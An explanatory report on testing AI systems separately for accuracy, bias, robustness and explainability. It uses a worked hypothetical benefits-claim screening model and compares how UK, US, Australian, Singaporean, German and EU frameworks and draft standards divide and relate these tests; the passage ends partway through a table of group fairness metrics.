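# Testing AI Systems Separately for Accuracy, Bias, Robustness and Explainability, and How the Results Affect One Another

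## What AI assurance is and the four properties it tests

AI assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that an AI system has the properties claimed for it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says the term comes from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. Both the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it can do this work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives a special role to outside firms because they can check a system independently, but it says the technical standards for these checks are still developing.

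Governments and standards bodies usually divide the testing of an AI system's trustworthiness into tracks. A track is the part of an assurance framework that covers one property, with its own tests and verdict. The four most common tracks cover accuracy, bias, robustness and explainability. Separate tracks are practical because the tests require different data and skills. But because all four properties belong to the same model, a failure or repair in one track can change the results in the others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk framework, that addressing such characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy.

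*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for British public bodies, defines testing as generating evidence, evaluation as interpreting that evidence in context, and assurance as the confidence that results. It also uses "testing" for checks on the whole system (software, data flows, screens) and "evaluation" for checks on only the model inside it. The two usages don't quite fit together, because running a model on sample cases generates evidence, which makes it testing in the first sense but evaluation in the second. The first usage is more useful for tracing how a test result leads to a decision. For example, a finding that a model decides 91% of cases correctly is evidence. Judging whether 91% is good enough for the job is evaluation, and assurance is the confidence an official needs before switching the system on.

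Ordinary software can be tested more directly. Suppose a benefit goes to people with an income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. A tester can learn how the rule behaves by trying claimants who meet both conditions, only one or neither, and a claimant who earns exactly £20,000. A model that has learned from data has no such short list of conditions, so its testers have to estimate how it behaves from a sample of cases, and the estimate can go out of date. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from Britain's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), likewise notes that these systems can work well in a lab and fail in real conditions.

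### A model that screens benefit claims

In a hypothetical example, a government department receives 10,000 benefit claims, some of them incorrect because of dishonesty or honest mistakes. The department uses a model, a program that has learned to do a task by finding patterns in past examples. The model gives each claim a score, and a higher score means the claim is more likely to be incorrect. The department chooses a threshold, and the model flags every claim that scores above it. An official checks each flagged claim before the department pays it.

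The department chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more incorrect claims but also delays more people who filled in the form correctly.

The past examples are the training data. To find out how well the model works, the department needs test data, which are other claims that were not used in training and whose right answers have been established. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes the two by purpose. Training data are used to fit the system's adjustable parameters, while testing data are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market or into service. The separation matters because a model can memorise its training data. Boban considers it a warning sign if a model scores 99% on its training data and 85% on fresh cases.

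In this example, the test data are the 10,000 claims, of which people in group A made 8,000 and people in group B made 2,000. In group A 800 claims are incorrect, and in group B 400 are. The base rate is the share of true cases in a population before any model is applied. A true case here is an incorrect claim, so the base rate is 10% in group A, 20% in group B and 12% overall. The model flags 1,000 claims in group A, 600 of them correctly, and 500 in group B, 300 of them correctly. In total, 900 of its 1,500 flags are right and 600 are wrong, and it misses 300 of the 1,200 incorrect claims.

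| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Model does not flag it | 300 | 8,200 | 8,500 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Three figures follow from the table:

- Accuracy, the share of all claims decided correctly, is (900 + 8,200) / 10,000 = 91%.
- Precision, the share of flagged claims that really are incorrect, is 900 / 1,500 = 60%.
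- Recall, the share of incorrect claims that the model finds, is 900 / 1,200 = 75%.

The 91% accuracy makes the model look better than it is. A department that used no model and flagged no claims would be right about all 8,800 correct claims and wrong about the other 1,200, which gives an accuracy of 88% and a recall of zero. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the same warning in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). Its example is an email filter that labels everything as spam, which is 90% accurate for an inbox where 90% of messages are spam but lets no genuine message through.

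Whether the model passes also depends on the threshold used. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) puts benefits triage in a high-risk tier with a default minimum accuracy of 92%, which this model misses by one point. The model would meet the 90% target in Boban's sample scorecard.

### What each property asks of the model

Accuracy is how often the model is right about claims like those it was built for. Everything in the table measures accuracy, and is only as reliable as the test data. NIST wants accuracy figures to come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing which claims really were incorrect. The ICO cautions that without this ground truth, a high score may mean only that the model agrees with the average opinion of the people who labelled the data. In the benefits case, the labels are officials'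 past decisions, which can be wrong.

Bias is an unwanted difference in a system's results or errors between groups of people. Testing this model for bias means checking whether its mistakes fall more heavily on group A or group B. The model flags one claim in eight from group A and one in four from group B, but incorrect claims are also twice as common in group B, so an assessor has to compare the errors in each group rather than just counting flags. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), on tools that predict reoffending, also identifies unequal base rates as a major complication in practice. Hiding the group from the model doesn't rule out bias. The UK government describes an audit of a recruitment tool that favoured candidates from a certain area, and a home address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

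Robustness is how well the model's performance holds when claims are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. A scanned form may be smudged, or a claimant may learn which answers keep the score low. More often, the data the model receives in use come to differ from the data its developers built it on, which is called distribution shift. This can complicate an assessment. Suppose the department simplifies its form and the number of incorrect claims halves, to 600 in 10,000. Suppose the model still finds 75% of them and still wrongly flags 6.8% of correct claims (600 out of 8,800 in the table; this share is the false positive rate). It will now flag about 450 claims rightly and 641 wrongly. Precision drops from 60% to 41%, so most flags are now mistakes. Accuracy, meanwhile, rises to 92%, enough to clear the floor that the model missed before, although the model has not changed and flagging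 no claims at all would give 94% accuracy.

Explainability is the extent to which people can learn why the model flagged a particular claim. The official who checks the claim wants to know where to look, and the claimant may want to contest the decision. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did and what the output means to the user. A common form of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input, such as income or household size, a share of the credit for the score. An explanation can be useless to the person reading it. It can also be clear and plausible but false, because it doesn't reflect what the model computed. Assessors use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects that computation.

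### How a failure in one track reaches another

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) examines five properties pair by pair: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of a model's uncertainty. In each of the ten pairs, work on one property could harm the other, and in nearly all of them the harm could run both ways. Cresswell looked for harmful interactions and left out helpful ones. The survey is good evidence that no pair is safe, but it is weak evidence of how large the damage usually is. Its examples also involve different mechanisms, which call for different responses from an assessor.

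One is a shared cause, a single fault that produces failures in several tracks. The best-known kind is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image models that recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on and fail when a cow is on a beach. It also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there. The paper argues that many seemingly unrelated failures come from shortcuts.

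Some shortcuts exist in the world, as with cows and grass, while others are introduced by whoever collects the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into its formal definition. The benefits department could easily introduce a shortcut. Suppose that in past years its officials checked paper claims closely and approved most online claims with little checking. The records then show errors mostly in paper claims, and the model learns to flag claims made on paper. If people in group B use paper more, they are wrongly flagged more often, and the model fails the bias tests. When the department retires the paper form, the model loses its main clue and fails the robustness tests. An official who asks why the model flagged a claim learns only that it came on paper. The model may still pass the accuracy tests, because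 test data from the same records contain the same pattern. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, tests on data of the same kind cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Three teams could spend months on separate repairs without fixing the records that caused all three problems.

A fix has a side effect when a change made to pass one track improves or worsens the result in another. Suppose the department raises the threshold for group B to reduce wrongful flags, and this removes 100 wrong flags and 50 right ones. Wrongful flags in group B fall by half. Accuracy rises slightly to 91.5% and precision to 63%, but recall drops from 75% to 71% because 50 more incorrect claims go unchecked. Whether the result in the accuracy track improves or worsens depends on which of these measures is used.

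Side effects can also come from the way developers train a model. Cresswell cites work on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and widen the differences in accuracy between classes of cases. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that such trade-offs arise because each property requires the model's output to stay the same under a particular kind of change, and these requirements can be incompatible. It is a position paper and doesn't establish how often a given pair of requirements conflict in a real system. Cresswell's advice to measure every other property again after any fix, not just accuracy, doesn't depend on that thesis.

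The remaining mechanism, the dependent test, requires no change to the model. A dependent test's verdict is valid only if something checked in another track also holds. For example, a reviewer who wants to know whether the benefits model takes account of a claimant's group might read the attributions for all 1,500 flags, find that group membership gets almost no credit, and pass the model on bias. That pass is valid only if the attributions are faithful. Cresswell reports that explanations can fail to show a model's reliance on sensitive attributes and so hide active discrimination. If the explainability track later finds the attributions unfaithful, the reviewer has no evidence for or against bias, and the department has to withdraw the pass and test for bias another way.

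## How government and standards documents divide the tests

In the benefits example, the reviewer who passed the model on bias relied on attributions that another team had not yet checked. Whether teams like these compare results depends partly on the framework they follow, and the main frameworks divide the tests differently. Some have no heading for accuracy, and several put two of the four properties under one heading. Most are guidance that organisations can adapt. The EU's division follows the articles of a binding law, but the most relevant articles don't apply yet, and in August 2026 standards bodies were still rearranging the documents that support them.

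### National frameworks

The UK's cross-government framework, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, lists 21 quality attributes and nine test modules, with a table that maps attributes to modules. Fairness and explainability are on both lists. Teams measure accuracy in the functionality module, but it is not a separate attribute. It comes under functional suitability, which is how far the system does the tasks specified for it. Robustness shares a module with adversarial testing and is not an attribute either. The nearest attribute is reliability, meaning stable performance under varying conditions. In its blog post, however, CDDO names robustness as one of the framework's core attributes.

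The mismatch could affect what a decision-maker sees. The framework's sample scorecard has lines for functional accuracy, performance, reliability, security and fairness, but none for robustness or explainability. Departments can add lines, but a team that copied the sample unchanged could run all nine modules and still hand over a summary that omits two of the four properties. The modules also overlap. The functionality module includes what most testers would call a robustness test, which checks that a little noise in the input, such as a 5% change in a medical image's brightness, doesn't change the prediction.

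In the United States, NIST's voluntary risk framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It groups accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable" and notes that the two can be in tension. Fairness is a separate characteristic, and explainability is grouped with interpretability. Attacks on a model fall mainly under "secure and resilient".

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, organises its advice by what is being tested, which may be a data set, a model trained on it, or a system that contains the model. It lists sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity and a complex dependence on training data as reasons why nobody can test a model exhaustively. Elsewhere, these would fall under robustness, explainability and bias testing respectively.

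Australia's technical standard for AI in government sets criteria that agencies "must" or "should" meet. Under *Statement 27*, agencies must test whether outputs are correct using metrics defined in advance, and the same criterion includes tests for fairness and bias. A separate criterion covers explainability, which agencies test by checking with a diverse group of people that the target audience can understand the outputs. Because this test measures comprehension, a clear explanation could pass even if it misrepresents how the system produced its output.

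Statement 28 covers robustness, together with safety and reliability. Agencies must try incorrect or harmful inputs, inject faults and run the system for long periods under extreme conditions. The standard recommends testing with deliberate attacks but does not require it. Statement 27 covers measuring performance under different operating conditions, which the standard calls calibration testing but other frameworks would count as robustness. Statement 26 uses "bias" in a second sense, to mean bias in the testing process. Agencies must reduce this bias, for example by giving testers and developers some independence from each other.

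The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, from Singapore, dates from 2022 and has covered generative AI since May 2025. It has 11 principles and 106 checks, most of them about a company's processes and the documents that prove them. Separate software tools run the technical tests. Safety has 17 checks, robustness ten, fairness six and explainability one, and there is no principle for accuracy. The number of checks is a poor measure of depth, but with only one for explainability, a reader would probably learn little about a system's explanations from a completed checklist.

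Germany's voluntary MISSION KI standard is for systems below the EU's high-risk threshold, particularly those of start-ups and smaller firms. The national academy of science and engineering, acatech, developed it with federal funding and completed it in November 2025. According to the *MISSION KI* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the standard has six dimensions. Performance and robustness form a single criterion under reliability, explainability is under transparency, and resistance to attacks is under cybersecurity. Non-discrimination is a separate dimension. Assessors grade the evidence from A to D, and the system must reach its target in every dimension.

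Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) for banks and insurers. It combines test criteria with suggested methods and tools, for both technical tests and document reviews. BSI wrote the catalogue in English because it supports the EU's AI Act and is meant for financial firms throughout the EU.

### The EU's law and its standards

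Most of the AI Act's testing requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, so the claims model would probably count as high-risk in an EU country.

The four properties fall under three articles. Article 10 governs the data used for training, validation and testing. It requires the provider (the company or public body that develops the system) to examine those data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm. Article 13 covers transparency, which includes enabling the people who use a system to interpret its output. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

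This arrangement treats bias mainly as a property of data and explainability as one part of a wider duty to inform users. A provider could fully describe the claims model's purpose, limits and error rates and still have weak evidence about why the model flagged a particular claim.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes further divisions within Article 15 in a non-binding guide for companies. Providers must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare robustness levels. The paragraph on errors and faults also covers bias. If a system continues to learn after its release, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This could happen with the claims model if officials checked only flagged claims and the model then learned from those checks. Extra flags in group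 B would produce extra recorded errors in group B, which would in turn justify more flags.

The article covers deliberately altered inputs in its paragraph on cybersecurity. The draft standards also place them under cybersecurity. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a project record from the German standards body, includes inputs designed to make a model err. In the EU, a test with smudged forms and a test with forms worded to mislead the model may therefore belong to different documents, although both test robustness.

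The articles set goals without test methods or pass marks. Companies are supposed to find the detail in harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write. The Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that once it has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies relying on that standard are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements (the "presumption of conformity").

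The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which it requested standards. Accuracy and robustness are separate areas, although Article 15 covers both. Bias and explainability are not listed as areas, but bias falls under the quality of data sets and explainability under transparency. CEN and CENELEC planned to meet five of the requests with one standard, EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, lists the five as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

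#### How EN 18229 came to have five parts

In late 2025 the standard had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's standards site. The European Trade Union Confederation, which tracks the work for outside participants, described the same two parts in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* in February 2026. By then the working group had dealt with objections to the draft of Part 2 and was about to submit it to the Commission.

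The first part was split up soon afterwards. In March, Serbia's standards institute, ISS, recorded a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. In May, Part 1, which now covered only logging, went to national standards bodies for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). At the end of that month, DIN opened a project for Part 3 that covered only human oversight. In Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from July, logging, transparency and human oversight each have a part, and no part covers accuracy or robustness.

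Accuracy and robustness returned as separate projects on 4 August 2026, when DIN opened Part 4, on accuracy (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* record), and Part 5, on robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector.

The changes have left some confusing references. DIN's record for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary about transparency. AESIA names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but StandICT.eu now lists that part as transparency. A draft on accuracy and robustness was nearly ready for the Commission in February, but in August both topics were at the start of new projects, which may reuse much of that draft.

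#### The bias standard and the new deadlines

Work on bias has gone further and has its own draft standard, prEN 18283. In February, ETUC reported that the working group aimed to submit it to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry in which national bodies comment and vote. DIN lists an English draft, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, dated November 2026.

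The draft covers bias that comes from an algorithm's design as well as from data, which is what Article 10 deals with. However, it covers only bias that the provider and the user organisation did not want, according to their own specification of the system. Read literally, the standard would not cover a difference that resulted from a department specifying closer checks on group B, even if discrimination law prohibited it.

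A draft standard can change greatly after an enquiry. EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, received 1,288 comments and failed to get the required votes in January 2026. Its committee revised it, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard in support of the Act. The standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, so it doesn't specify how to test any of the four properties.

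CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that delayed AI Act standards can also skip the final vote to save time if they pass their enquiry. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. If an expert points out that a recommended bias correction lowers accuracy, the standard might therefore not change until its second edition.

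Providers also have more time to comply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The December 2027 date would apply to the claims model.

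### Where each framework puts the four properties

The Defense Department's guidebook does not fit the table below because its main divisions are not properties.

| Framework | Accuracy | Bias | Robustness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cross-government framework | Functionality module | Bias and fairness module | Robustness and adversarial module | Explainability and transparency module |
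| NIST risk framework | Valid and reliable | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Valid and reliable | Explainable and interpretable |
| Australian technical standard | Functional performance (Statement 27) | Functional performance (Statement 27) | Statement 28 | Separate criterion in Statement 27 |
| AI Verify, Singapore | No principle of its own | Fairness | Robustness | Explainability |
| MISSION KI, Germany | Reliability | Non-discrimination | Reliability | Transparency |
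| EU AI Act | Article 15 | Article 10 | Article 15 | Article 13 |
| Draft European standards | EN 18229, Part 4 | prEN 18283 | EN 18229, Part 5 | EN 18229, Part 2 (transparency) |

When a framework puts two properties under one heading, the same people are likely to see both results. An Australian agency that raised the claims model's threshold for group B would rerun one set of tests. It would learn that wrongful flags in the group had fallen and, if recall was one of its metrics, that recall had fallen too. Under the European drafts, a company would find the drop in wrongful flags by following one standard and the drop in recall by following another. No framework in the table tests bias and explainability together, although a bias review that relies on attributions needs them to be tested together.

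International documents from ISO and IEC follow the same division. The main ones for each track are these:

- **Accuracy:** ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance measurement for tasks such as classification, and ISO/IEC 23282 covers the evaluation of language systems.
- **Bias:** ISO/IEC TR 24027 covers ways to measure and assess bias, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers its treatment in classification and regression.
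- **Robustness:** The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks, with statistical methods in Part 3.
- **Explainability:** ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers objectives and approaches, and ISO/IEC 12792 provides a taxonomy of transparency.

Portail Qualité listed 4213 and 23282 as still under development in July 2026. The scope of TR 24027 comes from CEN-CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023), and the scope of the statistical part from ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The letters in a document's number indicate its status, with TR standing for technical report and TS for technical specification. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the AI Act's standards, stresses that existing bias documents such as TS 12791 are not full standards.

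ISO/IEC 25059 defines a general quality model for AI systems. AESIA cites it for the view that robustness is part of reliability. This may explain why reliability is the UK attribute closest to robustness and why MISSION KI puts robustness under reliability.

### Why the documents separate the tests

The tests are divided partly because they need different expertise. In Europe, the working group on engineering aspects is drafting the bias standard, the group on foundational and societal aspects handles accuracy and robustness, and a third group handles cybersecurity. Germany's shadow committees are divided the same way, with data specialists working on bias and trustworthiness specialists on accuracy and robustness. The UK framework also gives different roles to data scientists, test engineers and legal or ethics advisers. Its bias module is one of the few parts where they must work together,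 because technical and legal teams should both review the results, and someone has to sign off any remaining disparity and give reasons.

Separate legal duties are another reason for separate tests. The UK module on bias supports compliance with the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination, while the module on explainability supports audit and accountability. In the EU, each harmonised standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to legal requirements. The annex is easier to write, and easier for the Commission to check, when the standard deals with one or two articles. This may be partly why EN 18229 was split, since each part now corresponds to one of the Commission's requests, but the project records contain no explanation.

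The frameworks also let evaluators choose tests that suit the system. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* points out that a simple system with fixed rules may not need elaborate adversarial testing, whereas one that learns from data would. The OECD entry gives the example of a system that distributes electricity. Discrimination matters little there because the system decides on technical parameters, but operators and regulators must be able to understand the decisions. In such cases, MISSION KI lets assessors set aside some dimensions, but never reliability.

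Choosing tests this way saves work, but someone has to judge which tests are relevant before the system has been tested. A department might decide that the claims model doesn't need a distribution shift test because the claim form hasn't changed for years. If the model relies on paper claims as a shortcut, the department would then skip the test most likely to reveal the problem.

The documents acknowledge some drawbacks of testing characteristics separately. NIST gives the plainest warning against addressing them one at a time. AESIA similarly considers robustness impossible to understand in isolation from related properties such as reliability and stability. It also describes a property called relevance, the size of each input's effect on the output, which assessors examine to confirm that the right factors support the system's accuracy. The robustness assessment therefore includes something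 close to an explainability test. Applied to the claims model, this test could reveal that the paper form had too much influence on the score.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a critique of the planned European standards, argues that what counts as robustness depends on the use, the data and the model. A tester therefore has to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable and which disturbances it should withstand. The planned standards apply across all sectors and don't yet include that detail, so the paper proposes adding layers of more specific standards.

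This argument applies to the split between Parts 4 and 5. A robustness test always measures the stability of some other property, and AESIA likewise lists preserving accuracy among the aims of robustness. If the accuracy part leaves the choice of metric open, the choice is also open in the robustness part. When the department simplified the benefits form, the model's accuracy rose but its precision fell, so the model would pass a robustness test of accuracy and fail one of precision. The two drafting teams can avoid this conflict only by agreeing on which measures the robustness tests should track.

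### What the documents require when a fix changes another result

The most common rule is to retest a model after it changes. Under the UK framework, teams should do this after any change, including new data, a new release or a change to the pipeline around the model. One of the framework's examples is a team that reruns its whole test suite after every monthly update. This would catch many side effects in any track, but the framework has no specific rule for a fix in one track that harms another.

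It is also unclear about what counts as a change. It gives adjusting a threshold as an example of a fairness mitigation, which a team could do without new data or a new model and keep its old accuracy result. In the sample scorecard, fairness "passed after mitigation" and functional accuracy met its target, but the scorecard doesn't show whether the team measured accuracy before or after the mitigation.

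Even rerunning every test will catch a side effect only if one of the metrics measures it. Raising the threshold for group B improves the claims model's accuracy slightly but lowers its recall, so a team that measured only accuracy would count the change as a success and miss the loss that a recall target would reveal. The UK framework lists precision and recall among the targets teams can set at the planning stage, and this may do more to catch side effects than the general instruction to retest.

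MISSION KI has a stricter rule about old results. An assessment applies only to the version that assessors examined, and it lapses if developers significantly modify the system, its purpose changes or outside conditions shift materially. A large repair therefore invalidates every result, including those for dimensions the developers weren't trying to improve. The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Both rules leave open whether a small repair counts as such a modification. The threshold change for group B, for example, removed only a tenth of the model's flags but affected both the bias and accuracy results.

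NIST gives more attention to how organisations choose between competing properties. Its framework describes trade-offs between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and between interpretability and privacy. It adds that when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy and so affect decisions about fairness. Analysis can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST leaves the decision to the organisation, which should make it openly and be able to justify it. Possible responses include recalibrating the system, reducing its impact and withdrawing it.

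Other documents contain less guidance on how test results affect one another. Australia's Statements 26 to 28 have no rule on this, and none of AI Verify's 11 principles covers how one principle affects the others. The Department of Defense covers design trade-offs in a section of about two pages, in a chapter on how testers work with people outside their profession.

The Spanish guide gives the most direct instruction. AESIA expects the provider to report any conflict between the Act's requirements for high-risk systems if it seriously damages robustness. The provider must also record which requirement it preferred and why, and everyone involved must make sure the conflict is resolved. For the claims model, this would produce a written record that the department accepted lower recall in return for fewer wrongful flags in group B. A later reviewer could then challenge that decision. The guide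 doesn't say how to measure such a conflict or how much loss is acceptable, and it has no legal force.

The AI Act itself imposes a broader binding duty. Under Article 9(4), a provider's risk management must consider how the requirements may interact and strike an appropriate balance between them. This comes closer than any other provision here to a legal obligation to look for side effects, but it includes no method. Companies would look for one in the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, which ETUC describes as providing methods to judge whether a set of measures keeps risk at an acceptable level. Judging the measures as a set could reveal conflicts between tracks, but the standard was still under development in July 2026.

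## Tests of accuracy and of bias

An organisation can balance one requirement against another only if it has sound test results for both. Accuracy and bias tests both compare the model's decisions with the right answers and count the errors, but accuracy tests count them over all cases and bias tests count them separately for each group. The two kinds of test therefore share most of their weaknesses, and poor test data could make both results wrong.

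### Keeping the test data separate

ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, is an international specification for testing models that sort cases into classes, as the benefits model does. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Under its rules, test data must not overlap with training data, and developers must not use test data to adjust a model's settings, which they do with separate validation data. A developer who tries 50 versions of the claims model and keeps the one with the best test score is choosing partly by luck. That version will probably do worse on new claims, even though it never trained on the test claims.

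Removing duplicates isn't always enough, because information about the answers can reach a model in less obvious ways, which testers call leakage. TS 4213 gives the example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers by their recordings. If one person's recordings are in both the training and the test data, the model can recognise the voice and repeat the answer it learned. Testers can prevent this by keeping all of each person's recordings in either the training or the test data. The benefits department would have the same problem with people who renew their claims every year. A repayment reference in its records would cause a worse problem, because officials add one only after they find an error. A model trained on that field would look almost perfect in the test, but its most useful field would be blank on new claims, because nobody has checked them yet.

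*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit scheme of the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and lists leakage among the common pitfalls in its audits. The scheme requires a precise statistical definition of the cases a system is meant for, and a test on independent samples of those cases.

TS 4213 also covers shortcuts that come from data collection, such as the paper claims in the benefits example, and calls them channel effects. One suggested remedy is to balance the channels, so that paper and online claims are equally common among correct and incorrect claims. A balanced test set could expose the model's reliance on paper, but it wouldn't fix the labels on online claims that officials barely checked.

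When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once. They then usually train a final model on all the data, which leaves no unseen data to test it on. The ten results help them choose between designs, but under TS 4213 they don't count as an assessment of the final model.

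### Choosing an accuracy metric

TS 4213 advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced. It suggests interpreting a score against a trivial baseline, such as the 88% accuracy the department would get by flagging nothing.

Precision and recall are more informative here, but they are two numbers, and people who want to rank models usually want one. The F1 score combines them. If TP is the number of incorrect claims that the model flags, FP the number of correct claims that it flags, and FN the number of incorrect claims that it misses, then

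F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1,800 / 2,700 = 0.67.

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. A more general version has a weight, β, which is above 1 if missed cases matter more and below 1 if false alarms do:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

The benefits model scores 0.71 with β = 2 and 0.63 with β = 0.5. Choosing β means deciding whether unpaid errors or delayed claimants matter more, so the department should choose it before anyone sees the results.

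All of these figures depend on the threshold. To compare models across thresholds, testers often plot recall against the false positive rate and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. TS 4213 describes AUROC as a poor fit for unbalanced data and a curve of precision against recall as a better one. For example, the benefits model has a false positive rate of only 6.8%, but correct claims are so common that it wrongly flags 600 people, who make up 40% of all flags.

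TS 4213 also recommends reporting where the test data came from, how the right answers were established, how reliable those answers are, and how many cases of each kind the model got right and wrong at representative thresholds. The list includes efforts to reduce bias in the data but not results for each group. A department could therefore follow it fully and report 91% accuracy without revealing that the model is 92.5% accurate in group A and 85% accurate in group B. Under the 92% floor for high-risk systems, the model would pass in group A but fall seven percentage points short in group B.

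The draft that will replace this specification, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, also covers models that predict quantities, group similar items or make recommendations.

### Calibration

The tests so far have used only the model's flags, but the scores behind the flags can also be right or wrong. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 30% of claims with a score of 0.3 are incorrect.

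Suppose the flagged claims have an average score of 0.8. An official would expect 80% of them to be incorrect, but only 60% are. Suppose the unflagged claims have an average score of 0.05, while 3.5% of them (300 of 8,500) are incorrect. The scores are then 20 points too high for flagged claims and 1.5 points too high for the rest. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of claims: 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 1.5, or about 4 points. This small average hides the large error in the flagged claims, the few that officials look at. The same can happen when testers use more than two score bands, as they normally do.

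Developers can often correct such scores without changing their order. If the department then moves its threshold to match, the model flags the same claims, so its accuracy, precision and recall don't change. Those three metrics therefore can't detect poor calibration. TS 4213 has no calibration metric either, so a department that shows scores to its officials, or uses them to forecast its workload, needs to add one.

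### How certain a result is

A test result is an estimate from a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. For a share p measured on n cases, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For recall, n is the number of true cases, not the size of the whole test set. Group B has 400 incorrect claims, and the model finds 75% of them. The formula gives 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.042, so recall in group B is between about 71% and 79%. If the department had tested a tenth as many claims, group B would have had only 40 incorrect ones, and the same 75% result would be consistent with a recall anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

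The accuracy estimate is more certain because it uses every claim. With 10,000 claims, the 91% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, which is small enough to conclude that the model misses the 92% floor and meets the 90% target in the UK framework's sample scorecard. With 1,000 claims, the margin would be 1.8 points, too wide to support either conclusion.

To compare two models on the same claims, testers can use the McNemar test, one of several in TS 4213. It considers only the claims that one model got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether one model made more of these errors than chance would explain. TS 4213 does not specify which test is best for which situation, but it recommends that evaluators report their significance tests or state that they did none.

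The interval accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. If officials mislabelled the test claims, or next year's claimants differ from those tested, a larger sample from the same records would narrow the interval without correcting the resulting error.

### Comparing errors between groups

A bias test uses the same counts, calculated separately for each group. In the formulas below, TN is the number of correct claims that the model does not flag. Each metric is satisfied when the share in its row is equal in both groups.

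| Metric | Share to compare | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / all claims | 1,000 / 8,000 = 12.5% | 500 / 2,000 = 25% |
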